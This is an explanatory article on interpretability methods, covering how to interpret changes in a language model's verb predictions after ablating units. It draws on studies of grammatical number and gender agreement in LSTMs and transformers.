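# Telling a language model's default answer from a represented feature in ablation experiments

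## Why a changed answer after ablation is ambiguous

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Without being given grammar rules, a good model continues "The boys near the car" with "greet" and not "greets". The verb has to agree with "boys", but "car" is closer and can lead the model to choose the singular. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. To find out which parts of the network encode grammatical number, researchers often ablate, or disable, some parts and check which verb the model now predicts. The ablated model still scores every word in its vocabulary, so it still gives an answer, which may now be "greets". This change is much harder to interpret as evidence about number than it looks.

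### From internal state to a verb form

The model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then updates the list at every position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so something about "boys" can reach the position where the verb is due. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, transform the information already at a position. Each head and each block adds its output to a running total. At the end, the model multiplies that total by a matrix with one column per vocabulary word, which gives each word a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the arithmetic in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs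 instead pass a state from word to word, but they also produce one score per vocabulary word.

A unit is one value in this internal state, such as a neuron's activation. Grammatical number might be represented in a single unit or spread over many units that also serve other features. If it is spread out, we need to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units whose value is high after plural subjects and low after singular ones.

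To find a direction, researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the internal state whether the subject was singular or plural. An accurate probe shows that the internal state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls this perhaps the most important concern about probing. Ablation is supposed to test whether the model uses the information. The experimenter overwrites a unit or direction with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zero or an average over many sentences, then runs the rest of the network and compares the outputs.

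### The margin as a sum

With two candidate verbs, one number is enough to describe the outcome. The margin is the logit of one form minus the logit of the other:

m(x) = logit("greet") − logit("greets")

A positive margin means that the model gives the plural verb a higher probability than the singular. The ratio of the plural verb's probability to the singular's is e to the power m, so a margin of 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) makes "greet" about seven times as likely as "greets", and a margin of 0 makes them equally likely. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the margin, as *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out for margins in general.

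Because heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, the margin is a sum as well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this on models of three to four billion parameters that had to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing a few examples. They added up what every head and every MLP contributed to the margin between two labels, and in the two models for which they give the figure the total differed from the model's own margin by less than 0.05 nats on average. For an ablation experiment it helps to collect the contributions into three groups:

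m(x) = evidence carried by the studied units + evidence from the rest of the network + a constant

One way to calculate the constant is to average each contribution over sentences that balance singular and plural nouns, then add up the averages. The constant also includes learned bias terms, which the network adds whatever the input. The evidence is the remainder, which varies from sentence to sentence. The following invented numbers show what can happen.

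| Beginning of sentence | Studied units | Rest of network | Constant | Margin, intact | Margin, first term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | +3 | −0.5 | −1 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| The boys near the cars | +3 | +0.5 | −1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| The boy near the car | −3 | −0.5 | −1 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| The boy near the cars | −3 | +0.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The intact model gets all four sentences right. Deleting the first term makes it answer "greets" every time. "The boys near the car" and "The boy near the car" then have the same margin, because no information about the subject reaches the output. The model still gives a definite answer, which happens to be correct for half of the sentences.

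In a real network, later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so deleting the first term can change the second. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this effect in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons per model carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could reach, 52 acted as counterweights, meaning that their contribution became more favourable to the original verdict when the neurons' signal was weakened. The directions had been picked for their link to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion is weak evidence about networks in general. Still, the margin after an ablation need not equal the old margin minus the deleted term, and an analyst who assumes it does will underestimate units with strong counterweights.

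### Four readings of a flip

Suppose "The boys near the car" flips from "greet" to "greets" when the experimenter ablates some units. One explanation, based on the table, is that the constant favoured "greets" all along and the number units had been outweighing it. The ablation would then have exposed the model's default answer, the one it prefers when no evidence about number reaches the output. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, drew this conclusion about twenty Italian LSTMs, which mostly chose singular verbs for plural subjects after losing a handful of units. They found no such bias for grammatical gender, so a model can have a default for one feature and none for another. Defaults can also change with the prompt. In Gao and Gao's models, the last MLPs favoured whichever label the prompt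 had shown most often, so this "constant" is the same only across prompts with the same mix of labels.

The verb could also flip because "car" is singular. If the constant in the table were zero, deleting the first term would still leave −0.5 for "The boys near the car", and this remaining cue would make the verb singular. Lakretz and colleagues found units that could provide such a cue, since they track number only over short distances and switch to the new value at each noun or verb. Changing "car" to "cars" helps to separate the two explanations, because a strong enough singular default would still produce "greets", while a verb that agrees with the nearest noun would become "greet".

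Leftover cues also appear well outside grammar. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ablation of the component that retrieves the first letter of a word. The model still ranked single letters highly, many of them other letters of the same word, such as "K", "E" and "A" for "break". When Gao and Gao removed 24 heads that work against the most recently seen label, the model became biased towards whichever label came last. Its average margin for the correct label still rose by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, so the average alone would suggest that the ablation had improved the model.

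The replacement value the experimenter chooses can also cause a flip. If a unit is 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, setting it to zero in "The boys near the car" gives the rest of the network the value it receives after "The boy". This replaces the plural signal with a singular one instead of removing the information about number. In the table, the first term would go from +3 to −3 rather than to 0, and the margin would fall to −4.5. If a unit is instead +2 in one case and −2 in the other, zero is halfway between them and does remove the signal. Ahmad and colleagues put all such interventions on one scale, where +1 is the intact value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value from the opposite input. Zeroing a unit or setting it to its average can fall at different points on that scale for different prompts.

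*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the two outcomes deletion and spoofing. Its example is a classifier with two labels that depends entirely on one component. Deleting the component's information should give each label a probability of one half, whereas inserting the value from an input with the other label produces the wrong label with certainty. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, values taken from an alternative input reduced accuracy more than zeros or averages did, and described them as "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". Researchers who swap values on purpose want this effect, but setting a value to zero can cause it by accident.

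The remaining possibility is general damage. An ablation may disturb so much of the internal state that the model can no longer use the context and shifts towards words that are common in all text. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that a model's output is closer to the word frequencies of a text corpus when the model is less confident, and identified neurons that move it there. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this shift to a single direction in the matrix that produces the logits. Their method splits the logits exactly into a frequency part, with a strength λ, and a part that depends on context. The frequency part favours the more common of two words by roughly λ times the logarithm of their frequency ratio. With λ at 0.5, a word three times as common as its rival gains about 0.55 nats, enough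 to decide a close case. Averaged over many passages, λ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the words, and it jumped when they spliced in a passage from a different article.

They disturbed the text there, not the units, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that a clumsy ablation has the same effect. Word frequency also doesn't explain every default. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports a failed attempt to counter a model's reliance on prior probabilities by blocking the word-frequency direction. As Lakretz and colleagues note, the English plural verb has the same form as the infinitive and the first and second person, which makes it far more common than the singular. In the running example, a pull towards frequent words would therefore probably turn "greets" into "greet". If the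 answer for the plural sentence changes to "greets", the cause is probably something other than frequency.

The margin may also miss damage because it compares only two words. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, ablated five neurons in the model Olmo and examined the ten most likely next words where a pronoun was expected. Personal pronouns became less likely, and unexpected words, including verbs, became more likely. Ablating random neurons had no significant effect, so the five neurons did matter for the task, but ablating them affected more than the choice between "he" and "she". Similarly, if ablation makes both "greet" and "greets" improbable, a higher probability for "greets" is weak evidence about grammatical number.

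### Three mistaken inferences

None of the four readings of the flip supports the conclusion that the network had represented "singular" somewhere and that the plural units had been covering it up. An exposed default produces the same "greets" whether the subject was "boy" or "boys". If zero was a bad choice of value, the ablation itself inserts the singular value. A drift towards frequent words has nothing to do with the subject. The model uses a singular that it has represented only if the attractor takes over, and that singular is the number of "car".

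High accuracy on one label can lead to the opposite error. After the deletion in the table, the model ignores the subject and always chooses a singular verb, so it is right about every singular subject and wrong about every plural one. Someone who tests only singular sentences may wrongly conclude that the model still recognizes singular subjects and must store that knowledge elsewhere. Including some plural sentences can still leave the score high, since the same model gets 75% on a test set with three singular sentences for every plural one.

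Gao and Gao found that such a contribution can be large even without ablation. When they used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", for sentences about animals and food, the margin for the correct label reached 5.4 nats in two of their models and 4.9 in the third. When they swapped the labels, so that the examples in the prompt conflicted with the words' meanings, the margin fell to nearly zero. About half of the original margin therefore came from the words' meanings. They could not have learned this from correct answers under the natural labels, because the examples and the meanings both favored the same label.

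The last error is to treat any drop in accuracy as proof that the ablated units encoded the feature. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total, that it had linked to grammatical categories. This changed the word class of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, against about 3.6% for random neurons, and the paper took the result as strong evidence that the neurons encode grammatical information. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used much the same design. Zeroing its "syntactic" neurons reduced accuracy by about 3%, and zeroing random ones by less than 1%, but the paper concluded that the ablation had degraded the model in general and had not isolated grammatical knowledge. The first contrast is far larger, but even a large contrast does not prove that the neurons encode grammar. Neurons that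 a selection method ranks highly may matter more for everything the model does, and many kinds of damage would be expected to change the predicted word's class.

Removing a unit can harm a model's performance even if the unit carries no information about number. Davies and Khakzar mention that later parts of a network may rely on an activation's usual value as an implicit bias term, so zeroing it removes a constant that other computations need. They also note that disabling random parts sometimes does as much harm as disabling carefully chosen ones.

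Gao and Gao had this problem when they tested whether the heads they had identified were enough for the task. They kept those heads and replaced the output of all the others at the position where the answer is due. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the margin for rare-word labels fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats. The margin was −0.83 when they kept a random set of heads and −0.82 when they kept none, so the test did not distinguish the identified heads from random ones. It did when the replacement values came from matching prompts. Keeping 79 identified heads then lowered the margin by 0.47 nats, while keeping a random set of about the same size lowered it by 0.98.

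## Grammatical number: when removing units produces the opposite answer

In a test of subject–verb agreement, the experimenter can set the numbers of the subject and the attractor separately. A network that falls back on a default answer after an ablation should therefore behave differently from one that starts to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. The best-known claim about a default here is that a network tends to produce singular verbs once it has lost the subject's number. This claim comes from experiments around 2020 on LSTMs, which transformers have since displaced.

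### Two units in an English LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English network with two layers of 650 units. Other researchers had trained it to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, without special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on sentence templates of increasing difficulty, from "The boy greets the guy" to "The boy near the car kindly greets the guy". They filled each template with varied words to get 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted a sentence as correct if the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

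Lakretz and colleagues then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. No other unit consistently reduced accuracy on such sentences to about 50%. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 did so only for singular ones, so they call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

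The choice of test sentences mattered a good deal. On natural sentences from a corpus, zeroing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing the singular unit changed accuracy by less than ten points. Anyone who used only those sentences would have missed the singular unit.

To see how a single unit can hold on to a number while other nouns go by, we need the two equations of an LSTM unit. The unit has a cell value C, which it carries from word to word, and an output h, which the rest of the network receives. At word t:

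C(t) = f(t) · C(t−1) + i(t) · C̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(C(t))

C̃ is a candidate for the new cell value and lies between −1 and 1. The other three letters are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell value reaches the rest of the network.

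In "The boys near the car", the forget gate of the plural unit drops at "boys", which clears the old value. The input gate opens and a negative value enters the cell. During "near the car", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so "car" can't overwrite the value stored at "boys". The output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's connections to plural verb forms are also negative, and a negative value times a negative weight raises the score of "greet". After "boy", the plural unit stays near zero and the singular unit goes through the same steps.

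Another unit, 1150, helps control these gates. It stays positive from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes between them, and drops right afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number until the verb appears.

The network still handled easy sentences such as "The boys greet the guy" after losing any single unit, so it must also carry number somewhere else. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of all units except 776 and 988 at the subject, then applied it at each later word of sentences whose attractor had the opposite number. They scored the probe by AUC, here the probability that it rates a random plural-subject sentence as more plural than a random singular-subject one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the order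 is always wrong. The AUC stayed fairly high up to the article before the attractor, then fell to about zero at the attractor itself. Losing the signal would have brought the AUC to 0.5, so a value near zero means that the units now carried the attractor's number.

Ten units in the second layer, the short-range number units, behave this way. Zeroing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than zeroing random sets of ten did. Ablating unit 776 left all ten working, so the damaged network had a strong cue about "car".

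### What the English network does without one of the units

An accuracy of 48.0% looks like guessing. The figures are easier to interpret as the share of sentences in which the network preferred the plural verb, with the four combinations of nouns side by side.

| Beginning of sentence | Unit set to zero | Plural verbs, intact | Plural verbs, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the cars | 776 (plural) | 99.0% | 78.3% |
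| The boys near the car | 776 (plural) | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars | 988 (singular) | 12.8% | 45.8% |
| The boy near the car | 988 (singular) | 0.8% | at most about 11% |

The last figure is a bound, because Lakretz and colleagues give no exact number where the loss was under 10%.

In all four ablated cases, neither long-range unit should be signalling a number. The experimenter has silenced one, and the other is near zero because it responds to the grammatical number the subject doesn't have. If these two units were the only source of information about the subject, "The boys near the cars" and "The boy near the cars" would now get plural verbs equally often, but the rates are 78.3% and 45.8%. The gap is at least as large when the attractor is "car". So the subject's number still affects the verb in some other way, possibly through small differences in the activity of the unit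 that wasn't silenced.

The attractor has about the same influence. Changing "car" to "cars" adds 30 points for plural subjects and about 35 for singular ones. Two opposing cues therefore roughly balance in "The boys near the car", which gives the 48.0%. A network with no cues would not have produced this pattern.

A fixed default doesn't fit the table. If the network had fallen back on the singular, it would have chosen a singular verb in most sentences with "boys" and "cars". A fallback on word frequency, which favours the plural in English, doesn't fit either, because "The boy near the car" kept its singular verb in about nine sentences out of ten. Averaged over the four combinations, the ablated network chose the plural in at most 46% of cases, so any lean towards the singular was slight.

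Sentences without an attractor are a cleaner test of a default, and they also give little evidence of one. For "The boys openly and deliberately greet", removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by 20 points, from 99.3% to 79.2%. For the singular version, removing the singular unit lowered it by 17 points, from 98.7% to 82%. If the model had a strong default towards either number, one of these drops should have been much larger than the other.

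Units 776 and 988 inhibit each other, so zeroing one may let the other take on a value it would not normally have. Zeroing both at once in sentences with attractors would have shown the network's default answer more directly, but the experiment didn't include this test.

### Twenty Italian networks

The claim about a singular default comes from the follow-up study in Italian. Lakretz and colleagues chose Italian partly because plural verb forms are much more frequent than singular ones in English. They took an existing Italian LSTM the same size as the English one and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the random starting weights.

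Zeroing a single unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the 20 networks. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked each network's units by how much ablating each one alone harmed performance, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with singular attractors, accuracy reached 50% after two units on average, and after fewer than four in every network. It kept falling, to about 10% on average, so the networks were choosing a singular verb for about nine out of ten plural subjects. Accuracy was higher for singular subjects with plural attractors in all 20 networks, both before and after the ablations. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the networks have a default bias towards the singular and that their long-range units are "mainly dedicated to plural".

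Zeroing such a unit can remove the number or change it, depending on how the unit encodes number. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top-ranked unit stored number across the attractor much as in English. Seven of these units were two-sided, positive for one number and negative for the other. The remaining twelve were one-sided, like the two English units.

The English network has a one-sided unit for each number. Zeroing the plural unit after "boys" leaves neither unit active, a combination that the rest of the network seldom receives from an intact sentence. If a network instead has a one-sided plural unit and no singular partner, zeroing that unit after "i ragazzi" (the boys) causes the accidental replacement described in the previous section. The network then produces a singular verb even if it has no separate preference for the singular.

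Unit 815 in the original Italian network is two-sided, so it allows a fairer test. Zeroing it alone cut accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with singular attractors, but only from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with plural attractors. The attractor opposed the subject in both cases, so if losing the subject signal had only let the attractor influence the answer, the two drops should have been more similar. Something other than the attractor seems to have supported the singular answers. This argument assumes that the unit's singular and plural values are about equally far from zero. If the plural value is farther away, zeroing the unit removes more of the signal for plural subjects, which could explain the difference without a default.

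The ten-unit ablations are harder to interpret in this way, even in networks whose top unit is two-sided. In the original Italian network, for example, the second-ranked unit is a one-sided plural unit, so zeroing the top two units together removes the number from the first and sets the second to its singular value.

### Default or attractor?

The most striking result, the fall to about 10%, comes from sentences like "The boys near the car". A singular default and attractor-following both predict "greets" here, and their predictions differ only when the attractor is plural.

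| Subject | Attractor | Verb under a singular default | Verb if it follows the attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | singular | singular |
| plural | singular | singular | singular |
| singular | plural | singular | plural |
| plural | plural | singular | plural |

The ten-unit ablations for number covered only the two combinations in which subject and attractor differ. If the damaged networks simply followed the attractor, accuracy should have collapsed for singular subjects with plural attractors, as it did for plural subjects with singular attractors. Instead, it was higher for singular subjects in all 20 networks, which is good evidence that the attractor doesn't fully explain the results.

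It is weaker evidence that the attractor plays no part. Suppose that a network without its number units has a constant pull of 1 nat towards the singular and a pull of 2 nats towards the attractor's number. It would then favour the singular by 3 nats after "The boys near the car" and the plural by 1 nat after "The boy near the cars". With some variation between sentences, singular subjects would still score better than plural ones, although the network would choose the attractor's number most of the time. The study's significance test compares the two conditions with each other, so it doesn't show whether singular subjects stayed above 50%.

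Plural subjects with plural attractors would be more decisive. In English, accuracy on them was still 78.3% without the plural unit. With an adverb before the verb, as in "The boys near the cars kindly greet", accuracy stayed within about ten points of its original 99.8%, while accuracy on the version with "car" fell from 99.2% to 63.7%. This pattern looks much more like agreement with the attractor than like a default. But the English experiment zeroed only one unit, and the Italian networks may well differ.

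The results also depend on which sentences the experimenters used to rank the units. Lakretz and colleagues say in their methods that they based the ranking on the agreement task, but they don't name a condition. Later they refer to the top units "identified for the PS condition" (plural subjects with singular attractors), and for the original Italian network they list the units whose removal did the most harm separately for the two conditions. After unit 815, one more unit had a significant effect on singular subjects with plural attractors, and three more did on plural subjects with singular attractors.

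If the experimenters ranked the units separately for each condition, the comparison is fair and quite strong, because performance on singular subjects fell less even after they removed the units most important for those subjects. If they used the ranking for plural subjects in both conditions, performance on singular subjects was bound to fall less.

Ranking units on plural subjects also selects units that push the verb towards the plural, including any that do so whatever the subject is. Zeroing ten of these units changes the constant part of the margin. The network would then lean towards the singular in every sentence, partly because of how the experimenters chose the units. A control could zero equally many units ranked on singular subjects and check for a lean towards the plural.

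The gender results are indirect evidence against a pure attractor explanation for number. Lakretz and colleagues ran the same cumulative ablation on the same 20 networks with sentences like "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" (the boy next to the woman is short), where the adjective has to be masculine to agree with "ragazzo" and the attractor, "donna", is feminine. With three units removed, mean accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects with feminine attractors and 52% for the reverse. A network that made the adjective agree with the attractor would have scored well below 50% on both. Removing the most important units for gender left the networks close to chance and did not make them consistently follow the nearest noun.

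The comparison isn't perfect. The search for short-range units in Italian covered number, where it found ten, so we don't know that gender has an equally strong short-range cue. Also, "è" separates the attractor from the adjective, whereas in the number sentences the verb comes right after the attractor.

Below-chance accuracy is not a reliable sign of a default. In sentences like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the inner verb, "watches", should agree with "farmer". When "boy" and "farmer" differed in number, the intact Italian network got this verb wrong more than half of the time. According to Lakretz and colleagues, this happens because the network has only a few long-range units, and these are already holding the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives, so the network predicts the inner verb from the outer subject. On this account, the wrong answer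 comes from the network's representation of another noun's number rather than from a default.

The Italian results make a lean towards the singular likely, and Lakretz and colleagues note that Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes had already split the English LSTM's output into contributions and reported default reasoning about number. It is less certain how much of the fall to 10% is due to this lean. The attractor and the choice of units could each account for part of it, as could setting one-sided units to zero, which gives them the value they take for a singular.

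### Agreement in transformers

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, ran a comparable ablation on six transformers, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, to find the smallest part of the internal state that a task depends on. The method finds directions along which the state varies a lot between prompts and which strongly affect the output. For agreement, one direction was enough in every model. It lay near the end of the network, for example in layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5.

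The 1,200 prompts were beginnings of sentences, such as "The key to the cabinets". Half had singular subjects and half had plural ones. In every prompt, the attractor had the opposite number from the subject. The margin was the sum of the logits for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was". Schiffman again used the AUC as the score. Here it is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject has a higher margin than a prompt with a singular one.

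| Model | Intact | Direction removed | Direction flipped | Only the direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.994 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.997 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.921 | 0.244 | 0.021 | 0.975 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.808 | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.918 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 0.886 | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.076 | 0.949 |

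Flipping means reflecting the state's position along the direction to the other side of the average, which turns a plural value into a singular one and vice versa. As expected, flipping the state for "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.71. When Schiffman applied the flip during free generation, GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Errors also appeared in verbs that weren't used to find the direction, such as "has", which suggests that the direction encodes number in general.

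Removing the direction was meant to remove information about number. A model without that information would score 0.5, as would a model with a fixed default that gave every prompt the same margin. All six models scored between 0.10 and 0.24, so the ablation inverted the order of the margins. In Gemma-2, the prompt with a singular subject had the higher plural margin in about 90% of pairs.

The ablation gives every prompt the same value along the removed direction, so it can't have inserted "singular" into plural prompts and "plural" into singular ones. The reversed order has to come from the rest of the state. The attractors are the obvious candidate, since each has the opposite number from the subject. The intact models fit this explanation too. Keeping only the number direction raised the score in all six, so the rest of the state was already lowering it before the ablation. Lakretz and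 colleagues had noticed something similar in the English LSTM, whose long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. The researchers suspected interference from the short-range units.

But the way the method chooses its direction can produce an inversion without any attractor. The clearest case is GPT-2 Large, where the direction lies in the final state, just before the logits. The margin there is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, so by the method's definition the direction is the covariance matrix of the states multiplied by those weights. This multiplication tilts the direction towards coordinates that vary a lot.

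Suppose one coordinate, a, is +3 after plural subjects and −3 after singular ones, another, b, is unrelated noise with a variance of 1, and the margin is a + b. The chosen direction is proportional to (9, 1), and removing it leaves a margin of about −0.10a + 0.88b. The ablation removes slightly more than the whole contribution of a, so a's coefficient becomes negative. If b is normally distributed, the AUC is now about 0.32, although the example contains no attractor. In general, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, what remains of such a weighted sum can never correlate positively with the state's position along the removed direction. We should therefore expect an AUC somewhat below 0.5 from this method, and the attractors may explain only part of the inversion.

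Prompts in which the attractor's number varies independently of the subject's can distinguish the two causes. A model that follows the attractor should score about 0.5 on them after the ablation, because the attractor's number doesn't predict the subject's. An overshoot like the one in the example would keep the score below 0.5. Schiffman used such prompts to compare the chosen direction with other candidates, but the scores in the table come only from prompts with opposing attractors.

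The AUC depends only on the order of the margins, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged, so an inverted AUC also does not mean that the models chose the wrong verb. In the invented figures of the previous section, deleting the number units left "The boys near the car" with a margin of −1.5 and "The boy near the cars" with −0.5. The model answers "greets" to both, as it would with a singular default, but the plural subject has the lower margin, so the AUC for this pair is 0. The same model can have both a strong default and a completely inverted AUC, and telling them apart requires the share of plural verbs for each combination of subject and attractor.

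## Where a default answer is stored in the network

An ablation can expose a default answer without showing which part of the network produces it. In the English LSTM of the previous section, the ablations gave little sign of a default. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the same network without disabling any part of it. They split each verb's score into parts due to chosen words, the rest of the sentence and the network's bias terms. The bias terms strongly favoured the singular overall, and for pronouns they favoured "he".

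### Splitting a score into words and bias terms

The LSTM has bias terms in two places. Each gate adds a learned constant to its input before it computes its value, and so does the candidate for the new cell value. These constants are the gate biases. The output bias comes later and consists of one constant per vocabulary word, which the network adds to that word's logit. If h is the state of the last layer just before the verb, D the matrix that turns this state into logits and b the output bias, the logits are

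z = D · h + b

Contextual decomposition, a method that Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, treats h as the sum of two parts. One part, β, comes from a chosen phrase such as "The boys", and the other, γ, comes from everything else. Multiplying by D keeps them apart:

z = D · β + D · γ + b

D · β is then the phrase's contribution to the logits.

Carrying β and γ through the gates is harder. The forget gate adds up a term from β, a term from γ and a bias term, then squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Squashing the total doesn't give the same result as squashing each term and adding the results, so the method needs a rule for dividing the gate's output among the terms. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which adds the terms one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

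Suppose the candidate for a cell value is tanh(1 + 2) = 0.995, where the 1 is a bias and the 2 is a word's contribution. If we add the bias first, it accounts for 0.762 and the word for the remaining 0.233. If we add the word first, it accounts for 0.964 and the bias for 0.031. Averaging the two orders gives 0.396 to the bias and 0.599 to the word.

Every gate value is now a sum, so when the LSTM multiplies gate values by cell values, multiplying out the forget and input gates gives 15 products. Some involve only β, while others combine β with γ or with a bias term. The analyst decides which products count towards β, then repeats the calculation at each word and in each layer until the verb is due. Jumelet and colleagues generalized the method by making this choice in several ways.

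To measure the subject's contribution, they put the subject into β and kept its products with the gate biases. They also kept products in which later words only control a gate, because "near the car" can affect when the stored number is output without changing the number.

To measure the contribution of the gate biases, the researchers kept every word out of β and started it from the bias terms and the network's initial state. The words of the sentence could still open and close the gates that β passed through, so the score labelled "gate biases alone" depends slightly on the sentence.

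### Singular in the gates, plural in the output bias

Jumelet and colleagues applied this to the agreement sentences that Lakretz and colleagues had written, and checked which verb form got the higher score from each part. The table shows the share of sentences in which the plural form scored higher. All columns include the output bias.

| Beginning of sentence | Whole network | Subject | Gate biases alone | Subject without gate biases |
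|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 0.8% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 27.3% |
| The boy near the cars | 12.8% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

With the gate biases alone, the singular verb scores higher than the plural in 98.8% of sentences like "The boy near the cars". That accuracy is above the whole network's 87.2%, but in sentences like "The boys near the car", the same score is right 0.0% of the time. The bias terms favor the singular almost regardless of the sentence. Even when both nouns are plural, the combination missing from the Italian ablations, the plural verb scores higher in only 7.0% of cases. The attractor can't explain this, because no noun's own signal enters the score.

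Unlike the gate biases, the output bias favors plural verbs, because it is higher on average for plural verb forms. In simple sentences such as "The boys greet the guy", the gate biases and the output bias together give a plural verb 32.7% of the time. Without the output bias, the figure falls to 7.7%. So the singular default in the gates is usually stronger than the plural default in the output bias.

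Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is the default and that the network needs explicit evidence from the subject to choose a plural verb. The results for plural subjects support this well, but singular nouns also carry a signal of their own, as we would expect from a network with a dedicated singular unit. In the last column, a singular subject still produces a singular verb in 72.7% of sentences with a singular attractor and 60.5% of those with a plural one. These figures rise to 88.7% and 83.5% if we also leave out the output bias.

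These last percentages depend heavily on how the method divides up the gates. Murdoch and colleagues always added the bias term first, which gives it a larger share, as in the tanh example. Jumelet and colleagues originally did the same and report both versions. With the bias first and the gate biases excluded, a singular subject produces a singular verb in only 14.8% of sentences with a singular attractor. The result for the gate biases alone hardly changes, with the singular verb preferred in 100% of sentences like "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the car". The singular preference of the gate biases is therefore a more robust finding than any estimate of how much singular verbs depend on it. Jumelet and colleagues also report similar results for another English LSTM.

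The size of a default also depends on where the analyst puts zero. Suppose the margin is +2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones. We can describe this as a constant of 0 with subjects that contribute +2 or −2, or equally well as a constant of −2 with plural subjects that contribute +4 and singular subjects that contribute nothing. Averaging over balanced sentences leads to the first description. Measuring from zero activity tends to lead to the second if the important units are one-sided, because a plural unit near zero adds nothing, so the singular answer has to come from the constants.

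This helps explain why the decomposition showed a strong default while the ablations showed a weak one. Zeroing a single number unit also left other cues to the subject and the attractor in place, so the gate biases never determined the answer alone. The decomposition divides up the score of an intact network, and the gates may take different values once the number units are removed.

### "He", "she" and word frequency

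For pronouns, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because", where either "he" or "she" could follow. They created 500 sentences for each combination of a male or female subject and object.

The output bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". If nothing else distinguished the two pronouns, this difference of 1.66 nats would make "he" about 5.3 times as likely as "she", or 84% against 16% if these were the only options. The gate biases also favor "he". Together with the output bias, they give "he" a higher score than "she" in 100% of sentences, even when both people are women. Without the output bias, they still do so in 92% to 98% of sentences.

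When both people are women, the whole network wrongly prefers "he" in only 1.2% of sentences. In the decomposition, the subject alone favours "she" in more than 99% of these sentences if we ignore the output bias, but "he" wins in 77.2% once we include it. A word like "nun" therefore almost always pushes towards "she", but usually by less than the 1.66 nats that the output bias adds towards "he".

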